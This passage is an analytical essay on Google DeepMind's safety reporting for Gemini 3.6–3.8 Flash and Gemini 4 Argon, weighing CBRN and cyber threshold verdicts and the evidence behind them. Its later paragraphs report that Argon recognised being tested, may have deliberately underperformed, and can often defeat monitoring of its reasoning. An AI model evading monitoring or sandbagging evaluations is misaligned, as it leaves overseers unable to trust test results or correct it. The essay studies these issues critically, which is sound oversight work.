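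Google DeepMind released 3.5 Flash in May 2026. King's July statement that no model had reached the critical level should therefore apply to it too, but the statement does not cover the alert threshold.

Google DeepMind's cards for the next three Flash models, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September), all state that the company had "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety". Because the wording is identical, readers can't tell whether Google made one improvement or three. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* adds that 3.8 Flash has safeguards against CBRN misuse.

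Google had also kept CBRN safeguards on 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, even though it judged both models to be below the alert threshold. The safeguards on 3.8 Flash therefore aren't evidence that the model was close to the CCL.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and made it available to everyone on 13 October. The same day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach to the model's safety and security.

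In the summary of its safety report, which Zvi quotes, Google describes a "significant step up in capability" over previous Gemini models in the areas the FSF covers. It also says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds: CBRN Uplift Level 1, for "biological information risks"; the CCL for cyber attacks; and a lower level for a model's ability to evade human oversight.

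"Unmitigated" means the finding applies to Argon without its safeguards. Google says it has added new safeguards in response, and its report includes separate tests of how well they cover CBRN topics and withstand attempts to bypass them.

"Approaching" is harder to interpret. It fits the alert threshold best, but the sentence would also be true of a model that might already have reached the CCL, which was Google's initial position on Deep Think. Zvi took the summary to mean that Argon had potentially crossed key thresholds. On the milder reading, Google isn't sure that the model is even close to the CCL. On either reading, this is Google's most serious CBRN verdict since Deep Think.

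Google never named the domain that triggered Deep Think's alert, but for Argon it identifies the danger as biological. The quoted sentence doesn't mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The CCL covers all four domains together, so a model could reach it through biology alone while offering little help in the other three.

Google also describes the possible uplift as "informational", which is a narrower claim than saying beginners could carry out an attack with Argon's help. But the CCL depends on expected harm, so Google must think that information alone could add a good deal of harm, perhaps by helping medium-resourced actors who already have the skills and equipment.

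The evidence fills about twelve pages of the report, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. Google starts with its threat models, then assesses the CCL, which gets the most space at about five pages. It next assesses the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), the level for significant but not severe harm. It then covers static tests, outside testing, and whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately did badly on them. Google calls the static tests "additional" and places them after both assessments, which suggests that they played a supporting role, as multiple-choice scores had for 3 Pro.

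The sentence in the summary does not specify which of these kinds of evidence persuaded Google, and the answer would affect how much weight the verdict deserves. Experts who had watched Argon solve problems at the critical stages of a scenario would have better grounds for concern than those who had seen only higher scores on written questions.

It also leaves open whether Argon has reached the TCL for CBRN. A model that may be close to causing severe harm can usually cause significant harm, so Argon might be expected to have reached the TCL. But the TCL puts more weight on likelihood, so Argon could be near the CCL because of one unlikely but terrible scenario without creating a material risk of smaller attacks.

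Argon's awareness of being tested makes the verdict less certain. Zvi found evidence both for and against the awareness affecting the results. He also reports that Argon's written reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring of it when it has a motive to. Doing so somewhat lowers its performance on hard tasks. Readable reasoning was some of the better evidence that Gemini 3 Pro wasn't hiding its abilities, but it is weaker evidence in Argon's case.

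If Argon did underperform, it may be closer to the biology CCL than Google thinks, or past it, and any reassuring results in the other domains would be less reliable.

Zvi also complained that he often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant, and that Google sometimes compared Argon with 3.8 Flash and sometimes with 3.1 Pro, choosing whichever made Argon look better. His clearest example concerned flattery of users, not weapons. In CBRN testing, comparing Argon with a weaker model would make the increase in dangerous ability look larger, so Google would have no reason to do it to improve its image. Such a comparison would still mislead readers about how quickly the danger was growing.

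The Argon verdict also bears on the dispute over Gemini 3 Pro. Version 3.1 of the FSF kept the CCL definition that Google had introduced in version 3.0. In November 2025, critics could have suspected that Google had written a definition no model would ever come near. Eleven months later, Google reported that Argon may have done so. This is good evidence that the definition can produce a result Google doesn't want. It doesn't show that Google was right about 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro, because a definition that identifies a large risk can still miss a smaller one.

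On 23 November 2026, Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, showed only one Gemini card newer than Argon's, for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. Google had not updated Argon's card since 13 October. Google settled the question about Deep Think in its report on the next major model, so outsiders may have to wait for the report on Argon's successor to learn whether Argon had reached the CCL.
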